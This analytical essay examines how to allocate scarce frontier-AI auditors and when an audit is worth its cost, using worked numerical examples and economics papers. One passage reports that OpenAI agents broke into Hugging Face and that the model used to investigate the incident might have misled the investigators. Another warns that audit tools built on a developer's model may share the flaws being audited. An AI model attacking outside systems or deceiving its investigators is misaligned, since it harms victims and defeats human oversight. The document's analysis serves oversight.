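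Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators choose work partly by the system's expected risk and partly by what they would learn, for instance from a new kind of access, rather than simply selling to the highest bidder. Choosing by risk should put audits in roughly the right order. What evaluators learn can improve later audits, but choosing work for that reason could leave a dangerous model waiting because auditing it would be routine.

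The scarcity price also differs from the value of adding an expert. Another 100 weeks would let the evaluator do C, so they are worth $9 million a year, or $90,000 a week. A payer deciding how much to spend on training new auditors should use the $90,000 figure instead of the $250,000 a week at stake in B.

### Choosing whom to check

The three payers in the example know what each audit is worth, but in practice often only the developers know. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies a payer with one prize to give and several candidates who all want it. Each candidate knows how much the payer would gain by choosing it. The payer can't charge or fine the candidates but can pay for a check that reveals the truth. One of the paper's examples is a venture capital firm deciding which start-up to fund.

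The best rule picks a favourite in advance. Each candidate's net claim is its claim minus the cost of checking it. If no rival's net claim exceeds a threshold, the favourite gets the prize and nobody is checked. Otherwise the payer checks the candidate with the highest net claim, which may be the favourite, and awards it the prize if its claim is true.

Suppose a government has one contract to award to developer X or developer Y. Either would bring the public a benefit of between $0 and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. Checking X costs $8 million because its systems are complicated, and checking Y costs $2 million. With these odds, and amounts in millions, the threshold for favouring a developer that costs c to check is

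√(200c) − c,

which is 32 for X and 18 for Y. The developer with the higher threshold should be the favourite, so X gets the contract without a check unless Y claims to be worth more than $34 million. The government then gains $63.5 million on average. It would gain about $61.8 million if it always checked the better claim, and $50 million if it never checked.

Neither developer can gain by lying, even though there is no fine. Y can win only with a claim that the government will check. If Y's claim is low, X wins without a check, whatever X says. Otherwise, X also has to pass a check to win.

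Ben-Porath and colleagues show that a candidate is more likely to be the favourite if it is more expensive to check, has better prospects or is more predictable. An AI developer might therefore gain by keeping messy records, which would make it more expensive to check. Their model treats the cost of checking as fixed, but real companies can influence it, so a payer shouldn't favour a company for a cost that the company could have avoided.

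The rule suits a shortage of auditors because each decision needs at most one check. It could help an investor choose among a few developers, or a government award a contract. It doesn't fit a safety regulator, who can approve all six developers' models or none of them. The payer must also know the odds for each developer, which are hard to estimate from so few cases. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Bayrak et al., 2022) studies the problem for a payer who is unsure of the odds.

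The number of candidates matters if the payer checks claims after making the award. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies this case, where the winner faces a limited penalty for a false claim. With many candidates, the payer should draw the winner at random from a shortlist of all those above a threshold and some below it. With few, the payer should choose the candidate with the highest claim but restrict the range of claims, so that an extravagant promise counts for no more than a good one. The rule for few candidates applies to an investor choosing among a handful of AI developers.

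### Watching past offenders

A regulator deals with the same developers year after year, so it can also use their records. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed dividing firms into two groups by past performance and treating the group with the worse record more severely. *Experimental study of Compliance and leverage* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tests the idea in a laboratory and explains that it is useful when the law caps fines, because a firm may comply even if doing so costs more in a given period than the penalty it expects for a violation.

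Suppose certain safeguards cost a developer $2 million a year and the maximum fine for neglecting them is $1 million. Even perfect annual audits of every developer wouldn't make them comply. Now suppose the regulator keeps a watch list. It audits developers on the list every year and takes them off after a clean result. Developers not on the list each have a 20 per cent chance of being audited, and any that fail pay the fine and go on the list.

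A developer on the list can neglect its safeguards and pay $1 million every year, or it can spend $2 million on safeguards for one year and leave the list. If it leaves, it can neglect them for five years on average before an audit catches it and it pays $1 million. The second option costs $3 million over six years, or $0.5 million a year, so the developer complies while it is on the list.

With six developers, this takes about two audits a year, and on average one developer is on the list and complying. Two random audits a year would have achieved nothing. But the other five developers are neglecting their safeguards, which might be tolerable for minor pollution but would be alarming for a model that could help someone build a weapon. Harrington's scheme suits frequent, small offences. A regulator that can stop a release needs the scheme less because it has a much larger penalty available.

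Records are also less informative when there are few developers. Two or three clean audits reveal little about a company whose models and managers may have changed since. And the regulator may not want to focus entirely on the worst offenders. Shimshack and Ward (2019) used data from the US Clean Water Act to study how an agency with limited resources should divide its efforts between frequent and infrequent violators. A threat takes fewer resources when the agency seldom has to carry it out, which is one reason to keep some pressure on developers that usually comply.

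### How a shortage lets lying spread

If the number of audits is fixed, each liar makes it safer for others to lie. Bassetto and Phelan (2008) prove in *Tax Riots* that a tax system that looks best by the usual methods can produce a "tax riot", in which households hide income because they expect others to. An earlier version by Phelan and Bassetto (2004) assumes that the government can audit only a limited number of households.

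Suppose six developers each have a one in three chance of reaching a milestone, and any that miss it can falsely claim success. The payer can afford one perfect audit and chooses at random which claimant to audit. If a developer caught lying loses three times what the lie would have gained it, lying is profitable on average whenever the chance of an audit is below 25 per cent.

A false claim has a 46 per cent chance of an audit on average if the other five developers are honest, because few of them are claiming success, but only a 17 per cent chance if they always claim success. Universal honesty and universal lying are therefore both self-sustaining with the same penalty and the same auditor. Even after years of honest reports, a payer could face a sudden wave of false ones simply because developers come to expect it.

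A second audit would prevent this. Even if all six claimed success, each would have a 33 per cent chance of being audited, which is enough to deter false claims. But as long as everyone is honest, the second audit finds nothing, so a payer who judged it by its findings would cut it.

In *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon propose a cheaper defence of enforcing in a fixed order of priority. In theory, this can make widespread compliance the only sensible outcome. The first person in the queue complies because they would certainly be caught otherwise. The next person can predict this, which puts them at the front, so they comply too, and so on down the queue.

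The method is less effective for audits because true claims also take up the auditor's time. In the example, the first developer is certain to be audited if it claims success. The second faces an audit only if the first makes no claim, a chance of 67 per cent. The chance falls to 44 per cent for the third and 30 per cent for the fourth, which is still enough to deter them. The fifth faces only a 20 per cent chance and will lie if it misses the milestone, so it always claims success and the sixth never faces an audit. The order works better where the payer can see at no cost who has failed to comply, for example when developers haven't submitted a required report.

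Both papers are meant for settings with many taxpayers. With only six developers, reliable checks on a few can greatly raise the chance of an audit for the rest. If on-site evaluators keep three developers honest, the payer can reserve its one audit for the other three, and each of those faces at least a 33 per cent chance of being audited if it claims success. But six companies can also watch one another closely, so they would quickly notice if false claims went unpunished.

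### Academics and mixed teams

Universities are the largest source of new auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, many of whom already have the technical skills and would welcome the extra income. They doubt that a big enough pool of disinterested auditors will develop quickly without these academics.

But training takes up existing auditors' time. Suppose ten academics each work 10 weeks a year, enough to carry out audit C, and each needs four weeks of training from an existing auditor. If those 40 weeks come out of audit B, the training costs $10 million in losses that B would have averted. C then averts $9 million a year, so the training pays for itself in the second year, unless the academics have left by then. Many will be looking for jobs at the companies they audit. They also need to publish to advance their careers,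 but much of what they learn in an audit will be confidential.

Accounting and security firms can contribute sooner because they already have large staffs who test companies' access controls, interview employees and examine records. Brundage and colleagues suggest that they work with specialist AI evaluators as subcontractors or in a consortium. In the example, audits A, B and C all fit into 400 specialist weeks if other professionals can take over a fifth of the work.

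Anthropic's partnership with Accenture is an early test of this model. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Desai describes another example, a certification scheme for AI agents. In this scheme, AICPA, an American accountants' body, combines its standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests from AIUC, an AI certification company.

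The well-known firm may sign a report whose most important part it doesn't understand. Large teams can also leave gaps that each member assumes someone else is covering. Brundage and colleagues therefore want one lead auditor to be responsible for the entire audit. That person needs enough technical knowledge to challenge the specialists, so mixed teams reduce but don't eliminate the need for scarce experts.

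### Accreditation

Accreditation doesn't create experts by itself, but it can make becoming one worthwhile. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. A-LIGN would probably benefit from accreditation rules, but the argument matches what happened in Gujarat, where plants could buy a worthless report for less than half the cost of a proper one.

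Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further qualifications in areas such as biosecurity. People without a certificate could gain experience by doing limited technical work under supervision. A public list of accredited auditors would also make it harder for a developer in Europe to claim it couldn't find anyone qualified.

The objection is that nobody yet knows exactly what the examination should test. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports many questions about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. A certificate based on last year's methods might admit people who are good at paperwork and exclude an excellent researcher who never took the course. Making it compulsory too early would worsen the shortage.

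Legal risk can also shrink the pool. Auditors usually have far less money than developers, and one lawsuit could cost much more than the audit fee. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may sensibly refuse the most dangerous systems for this reason. The legal protection they propose for good-faith auditing would help, as long as at least one of the auditor and the developer remains liable.

### Automation with AI

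AI tools can run tests, search logs and compare thousands of documents with a company's stated policies. Brundage and colleagues expect frontier AI auditing to rely heavily on automation because the field has to grow much faster than financial auditing did. They also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive for a developer to show auditors directly.

Suppose these tasks take up 60 per cent of an audit and AI does them in a quarter of the time. The audit then needs 55 per cent of the original expert time, or 65 per cent if checking the AI's work adds 10 per cent of the original time. At 65 per cent, audits A, B and C together take 325 weeks instead of 500. Automating these tasks can save at most 60 per cent of the original time, because experts still have to interview staff and judge what the evidence means.

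Automated audits can also fail together, because auditors who use the same model to read logs will all miss what it misses. If the tool runs on the developer's own model, it may share the flaw the auditor is looking for. A summary of secret material is only as trustworthy as the system that wrote it. Auditors can reduce these risks by using tools from several companies, planting known problems to see whether the tools find them, and reading a random sample of the original records.

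### Hiring people who already do safety work

An auditor can grow fastest by hiring from developers' safety teams or from government testers, because these people need little training. But their former employers lose their work. Ten recruits from a developer's safety team would give the auditor about 400 more expert-weeks a year, worth $9 million if only audit C is waiting. If the ten were preventing more harm than that in their old jobs, the move reduces safety overall.

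It also weakens the internal controls that the auditors are supposed to examine, so a developer that loses its best safety staff may get a more accurate report on a worse system. Recruits may also hold shares in their former employer, which they can't always sell quickly because many of these companies are private. Brundage and colleagues would bar shareholders from leading an audit of the company but let them do narrow technical work if they disclose their holdings, so only some of the recruits could work without restrictions.

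Governments are vulnerable for a different reason. Brundage and colleagues note that most of them struggle to recruit and keep enough experts. Britain's AI Security Institute could lose nearly a fifth of its technical staff if private auditors hired 20 of them. It would then have to drop some tests that private firms can't do, such as those that depend on classified information. With billions of dollars now promised for private evaluation, losing staff seems more likely than a shortage of funds. A funder that wants to enlarge the pool should ask how many auditors it will employ and how many of them will be new to safety work.

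### Audits under a rushed mandate

A law or promise can increase demand for audits overnight, but training an auditor takes much longer. If every company must have an audit and there aren't enough experts, auditors will probably do each one less thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators in 2025 already rarely had more than a few weeks, and sometimes had only days.

Suppose a mandate requires audits A, B and C, but only 400 expert-weeks are available, so each audit gets four-fifths of the time it needs. If each then averts four-fifths of the loss, together they avert $95 million. Doing A and B in full and refusing C would avert $110 million. The mandate does better only if the shortened audits still avert more than about 92 per cent of the losses. They might where the last weeks of an audit find little, but not where the auditor needs those weeks to look for deliberate concealment.

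A mandate gives auditors a reason to expand, which a voluntary request may never do. A regulator can keep this advantage by announcing the requirement early, starting with the riskiest developers and raising the assurance level as the pool of auditors grows. The accord instead gives all six companies the same deadline for hiring auditors, with less than a month's notice, so they may hire whoever is available.

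Brundage and colleagues want public reports at least quarterly on how much audit capacity exists, how fast it is growing and how good the audits are. They propose measuring, among other things, whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If agreement falls as the number of audits rises, lawmakers would have a warning that they were asking for more audits than the experts could do well.

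## Working out whether a given audit is worth its cost

An audit is worth buying if the losses it prevents outweigh everything it uses up. One formula for comparing them applies to a payer who would otherwise act on the developer's report, by paying out money or allowing a model to be sold, but who won't act if the auditor rejects the report.

### The rule

Let a be the chance that the report is false if no audit is coming, and b the chance that it is false if the developer knows an audit is coming. L is the average loss from acting on a false report, q the detection rate, f the false alarm rate, and H the cost of a false alarm.

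Without an audit, the payer loses aL on average. With one, a false report arrives with probability b and gets past the auditor with probability 1 − q, so the average loss is b(1 − q)L. The auditor also rejects a true report with probability (1 − b)f, which costs H. The audit's benefit is therefore

(a − b)L + bqL − (1 − b)fH.

The term (a − b)L is the value of deterrence. It is zero if the developer learns of the audit only after writing the report, or if penalties are too small, given the chance of exposure, to deter lying. It can be negative, because staff who expect an auditor to catch their mistakes may check their own work less carefully.

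The next term, bqL, is the value of catching the false reports that remain. It depends on the payer's power to act. A regulator that stops only a quarter of the releases an auditor rejects gets a quarter of this benefit. The last term is the harm to developers, investors and customers when an auditor wrongly rejects a true report.

L is the average loss across all false reports, most of which would cause no disaster. If acting on a false safety report brings a 2 per cent chance of $1 trillion in damage, L is $20 billion.

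The payer should compare the audit's benefit with the combined cost of the experts' time, access and delay, and keeping the auditor honest. The fee and the experts' scarcity price both measure the cost of that time, so only one of them should be counted. An investor who looks only at its own interests should use the fee, and a regulator should use whichever is larger.

### What audits cost

Published figures suggest that fees for outside testing are small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI estimates that put the most expensive runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* cites two responses to the US government's request for comments on AI audits. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the cost of audits at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", and another group called it modest next to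 the cost of development.

The most detailed estimate dates from the negotiations over the EU AI Act. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) calculated what a strict draft would cost developers, and put outside evaluation at about €101,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and €410,000 for one trained with 10²⁶. For the larger model, it assumed 30 days of expert work at $3,000 a day (about €83,000), €103,000 for the developer's own staff and €30,000 for support, or €216,000 per evaluation. It also assumed that 90 per cent of such models would fail and need a second evaluation, so the average model would need 1.9 evaluations, which gives the €410,000 total.

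The developer's staff time therefore costs more than the experts. The total is still only 0.02 per cent of the €2 billion that The Future Society thought such a model would require. The group wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to find them affordable, though it chose several assumptions that raise the cost. A bigger limitation is that 30 expert-days is six weeks of one person's work, which is enough for a set of tests but not for an investigation of the company.

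British contracts for specific pieces of work had similar prices. AISI (2024), the government institute that tests frontier models, agreed to pay £298,630 for a roughly four-and-a-half-month study of the weak points and safeguards of selected closed AI systems. Attempts by human experts to break a model's security cost £160,750, and only one supplier could do the work, according to DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*, a notice from the institute's parent department.

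Longer programmes cost millions. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), a contract for research and tests of cyber and autonomous capabilities is worth £5 million, twice the initial estimate, and attracted 18 bids. The EU's AI Office planned to spend €9.08 million on outside help assessing the risks of general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

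Expert time costs somewhat more than the $10,000 a week assumed in the examples of scarce auditors. The Future Society's daily rate comes to $15,000 for a five-day week. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that AVERI, the institute that promotes frontier AI auditing, set out to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $464,000 per person per year, or $11,600 for each of 40 working weeks.

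Computing can cost as much as the experts. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used about $400,000 of computing credits (The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026)). METR had an OpenAI model read the records of about 1,200 agents, including more than 70,000 messages, and the work took six days instead of the planned two. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, which left METR dependent on the company it was investigating for both its budget and its main tool. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

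Even routine tests become expensive when the auditor needs a reliable answer. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a project that spent about $40,000 to run nine models once through nine sets of tasks. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. The repeats matter because an AI agent that succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks in a single run may succeed on only 25 per cent if it has to get each one right eight times in a row.

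Financial audit fees are a rough guide to what mature AI audits might cost. S&P 500 companies pay a median of $7.96 million a year and an average of $12.2 million, according to FERF's *Audit Fees Stable, But One-Third of Finance Leaders Are Questioning the Value*. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading developers pay perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate this at roughly $10–50 million, in the same range as those audit fees.

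### The costs that no invoice shows

A developer needs procedures and records before an auditor can check them. CEPS, a think tank that studied the cost of the AI Act for the EU, estimated in 2021 that a company with no quality management system would spend €193,000–€330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Large developers presumably have much of this already.

Delay can easily cost more than the fee. If a release were worth a hypothetical $2 million a day to a developer, an audit that overran by four days, as METR's did, would cost the developer $8 million, or 20 times what METR's investigation used in computing credits.

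An auditor's access also creates a risk of theft. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes how an attacker found a badly secured METR application, stole its credentials and used METR's computing credits for three weeks. METR didn't notice because its own tests normally use so much computing. A thief who found a developer's secrets on an auditor's system could do far more damage.

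Few published figures cover the cost of keeping an auditor honest. A British government notice on Find a Tender lists a review of the AI Security Institute's risk assessment methods at about £64,000. Such a review is much cheaper than repeating an audit, but it won't reveal whether the auditor hid a finding.

### An investor's case

Suppose an investor will pay a developer $500 million if its model has reached a milestone, and the developer reports that it has. The figures here are invented. The investor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the report is false, in which case the investor would lose the full $500 million. An audit would catch 60 per cent of false reports and reject 2 per cent of true ones. Refusing to fund a good project would cost the investor $100 million.

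The developer has already written its report, so the audit can't deter a lie, and a and b are both 5 per cent. The benefit is

0.05 × 0.6 × 500 − 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 15 − 1.9 = 13.1.

The audit costs 11: 3 for the fee, 1.5 for staff time, 4.5 for delay, 1 for the risk of a leak, and 1 for occasional second audits. It is therefore worth its cost, but only by 2.1. It would no longer be worth it if the detection rate fell below about 52 per cent, the chance of a false report fell below 4.3 per cent, or the loss fell below 430.

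The scarcity price could also reverse the answer. If the same experts could do another audit worth 9 to someone else, the true cost is 17 instead of 11, because 9 replaces the fee of 3. The investor would still buy the audit, since it pays only the fee, but the experts would do more good elsewhere.

Deterrence makes audits much more attractive. Suppose that the 5 per cent consists of 4 per cent lies and 1 per cent honest errors, and that announcing audits in advance stops all the lies. The benefit rises to

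0.04 × 500 + 0.01 × 0.6 × 500 − 0.99 × 0.02 × 100 ≈ 21.0.

Nearly all of the audit's benefit now comes from deterring lies. An investor with many such reports could audit a random quarter of them and deter just as many lies, as long as a caught liar loses almost six times what the lie would have gained. The average benefit per report would then be about 20.3 and the average cost 2.75, for a net gain of 17.5, compared with 10.0 if the investor audited every report.

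### A regulator's case

Now suppose a regulator must decide whether to allow a release, and the developer reports that the model is safe. There is a 2 per cent chance that the report is false, and acting on a false report would cause an average loss of 20,000 ($20 billion). The auditor rejects 5 per cent of true reports, and wrongly blocking a safe model costs 500. As before, the audit has no deterrent effect.

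With a detection rate of 50 per cent, the benefit is

0.02 × 0.5 × 20,000 − 0.98 × 0.05 × 500 = 200 − 24.5 = 175.5.

This would justify even a very expensive audit. But if the detection rate is only 5 per cent, catching false reports is worth 20 and false alarms cause 24.5 of harm, so the net benefit is −4.5 before the regulator pays any fee. The detection rate has to exceed about 6 per cent for the audit to do more good than harm.

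The weak audit does harm because the auditor rejects true and false reports equally often, so a rejection is no evidence that a report is false. A regulator that knew this could ignore the result and lose only the cost of the audit. In practice, the regulator might struggle to approve a model that an official auditor had just rejected. A detection rate this low is realistic for some questions, such as whether the developer has hidden a training run.

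The table shows how the benefits change when one input changes and the others stay the same. Since there is no deterrence, b always equals a.

| Change | Investor's benefit (cost 11) | Regulator's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 175.5 |
| a halved | 5.6 | 75.3 |
| a doubled | 28.2 | 376.0 |
| q halved | 5.6 | 75.5 |
| q raised by half | 20.6 | 275.5 |
| L halved | 5.6 | 75.5 |
| L doubled | 28.1 | 375.5 |

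Halving any one of the three makes the investor's audit cost more than it is worth, while the regulator's remains worthwhile unless it costs more than about 75. If all three are half as large as the payer thought, both benefits nearly disappear, because the false alarms remain.

### What nobody can yet estimate

An investor can read its own loss from the contract and get a quote for the audit fee, but the other inputs are much harder to estimate.

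Nobody knows how often frontier developers' reports are false, because outsiders have checked so few of them. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a false report is below the break-even point of 4.3 per cent, the investor would need about 70 perfect audits in a row to find nothing false. With six developers and one audit each per year, that would take almost 12 years, and the companies would be very different by then. Nobody has measured how much audits deter false reports in AI either, and the results from Gujarat may not apply to AI.

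The detection rate is easier to study, because a developer could plant known faults in its records and models and count how many the auditor finds. But small trials leave a wide margin of error. If an auditor finds 12 of 20 planted faults, the measured rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 per cent. The investor's break-even point of 52 per cent is well inside that range. Planted faults may also be easier to find than something a developer wants to hide.

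The rate also depends on the auditor's budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that tests that limit how much computing an AI agent can use may miss substantial abilities. But spending more doesn't guarantee a better test. In one comparison from Hugging Face, an agent that cost $1,577 to test completed 40 per cent of a set of web tasks, while another that cost $171 completed 42 per cent.

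A regulator mostly has to guess L and H, because no record of AI catastrophes exists from which to calculate an average loss, and nobody sees the benefits that a wrongly blocked model would have brought. The regulator can't see the scarcity price either, because evaluators don't publish the value of the audits they turn down.

A payer can get around some of this by working backwards. The investor needs the audit to prevent at least 12.9 in losses, which is the cost of 11 plus 1.9 for false alarms. Dividing by 500 gives about 2.6 per cent, so the investor only has to judge whether the chance that the audit will expose a false report is higher than that. If the regulator's audit costs 30, the threshold is about 0.27 per cent. A payer may be able to make this judgement without being able to estimate a and q separately.

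### Losses that fall on outsiders

Suppose the developer's report concerns the security of its stored models, and the investor again stands to lose 500 if it is false. If the detection rate is 50 per cent, the audit is worth 10.6 to the investor, slightly less than its cost of 11, so the investor won't buy it. But a thief could use a stolen model to attack other companies. If the attacks would cost those companies 1,000, the audit is worth 35.6 to everyone together, more than three times its cost.

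An investor may gain from a false safety report if the report brings the release forward and the investor sells its stake before anything goes wrong.

Koivula and Tlaie want robust liability laws so that developers have to pay for the harm their systems cause. Investors would then care about this harm, because it would reduce the value of the company. But shareholders can normally lose no more than they invested, so an investor with $500 million at stake ignores most of a $20 billion loss, even if the developer is liable for all of it.

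Insurers could take on part of the remainder. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers offer lower premiums to developers that pass credible assessments. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' outstanding requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover. But an insurer also counts losses only up to its policy limit, so a $1 billion policy would cover a twentieth of the $20 billion loss.

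A regulator should count all these losses, which is the main reason it may need an audit that no investor would pay for. A national regulator may still overlook harm in other countries. Regulators should also count the harm that false alarms cause to outsiders. This harm is easy to forget because the people affected never learn what they missed, such as patients who would have benefited from a model the regulator wrongly blocked.

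### When the possible loss is enormous

One objection to the formula is that it makes any audit look worthwhile if the catastrophe is big enough. If L in the regulator's case is $2 trillion, even the audit with a 5 per cent detection rate seems to be worth almost $2 billion.

That result can't be right, because the audit provides no information. An auditor who rejected one model in 20 at random would produce the same $2 billion. The apparent benefit comes entirely from blocking some releases, and if releases are that dangerous, the regulator should block them all. The formula fails here because it assumes that the regulator would otherwise approve the model.

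The regulator should instead compare the audit with the better of its two alternatives, approving without an audit and refusing. Suppose refusing a safe model always costs 500. On average, refusing every model then costs 0.98 × 500 = 490, and approving every model costs 0.02 × L, so refusing is better once L exceeds 24,500. The table gives the value of an audit before subtracting its cost, assuming the regulator makes the best use of the result.

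| L | Best choice without an audit | Value at q = 50% | Value at q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Approve | 75.5 | 155.5 |
| 20,000 | Approve | 175.5 | 335.5 |
| 24,500 | Either | 220.5 | 416.5 |
| 40,000 | Refuse | 65.5 | 385.5 |
| 50,000 | Refuse | 0 | 365.5 |

As the possible loss grows, the value of the weaker audit peaks at 220.5 and then falls. At a loss of 50,000, it is worth nothing, because the regulator should refuse the model even after a clean result. The stronger audit is still worth 365.5, because its clean result is strong enough evidence for the regulator to allow a useful model. When the danger is greater, the regulator therefore needs a better audit, and should refuse the model if no good enough audit exists. An audit is worth much less to a regulator without the power to refuse.

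A shortage of experts limits the choice further. Suppose L is 20,000 and the regulator has 400 expert-weeks. It could use them all on one developer and catch 50 per cent of false reports, which is worth 175.5. Or it could use 100 weeks on each of four similar developers. If these lighter audits catch 10 per cent of false reports, they are worth 15.5 each, or 62 in total, so the single thorough audit is better. If they catch 20 per cent, they are worth 222 in total, and the regulator should audit all four. To choose, the regulator has to know how much more an auditor finds with 400 weeks than with 100. Knowing that the possible loss is huge isn't enough, because a larger loss raises the value of both options.
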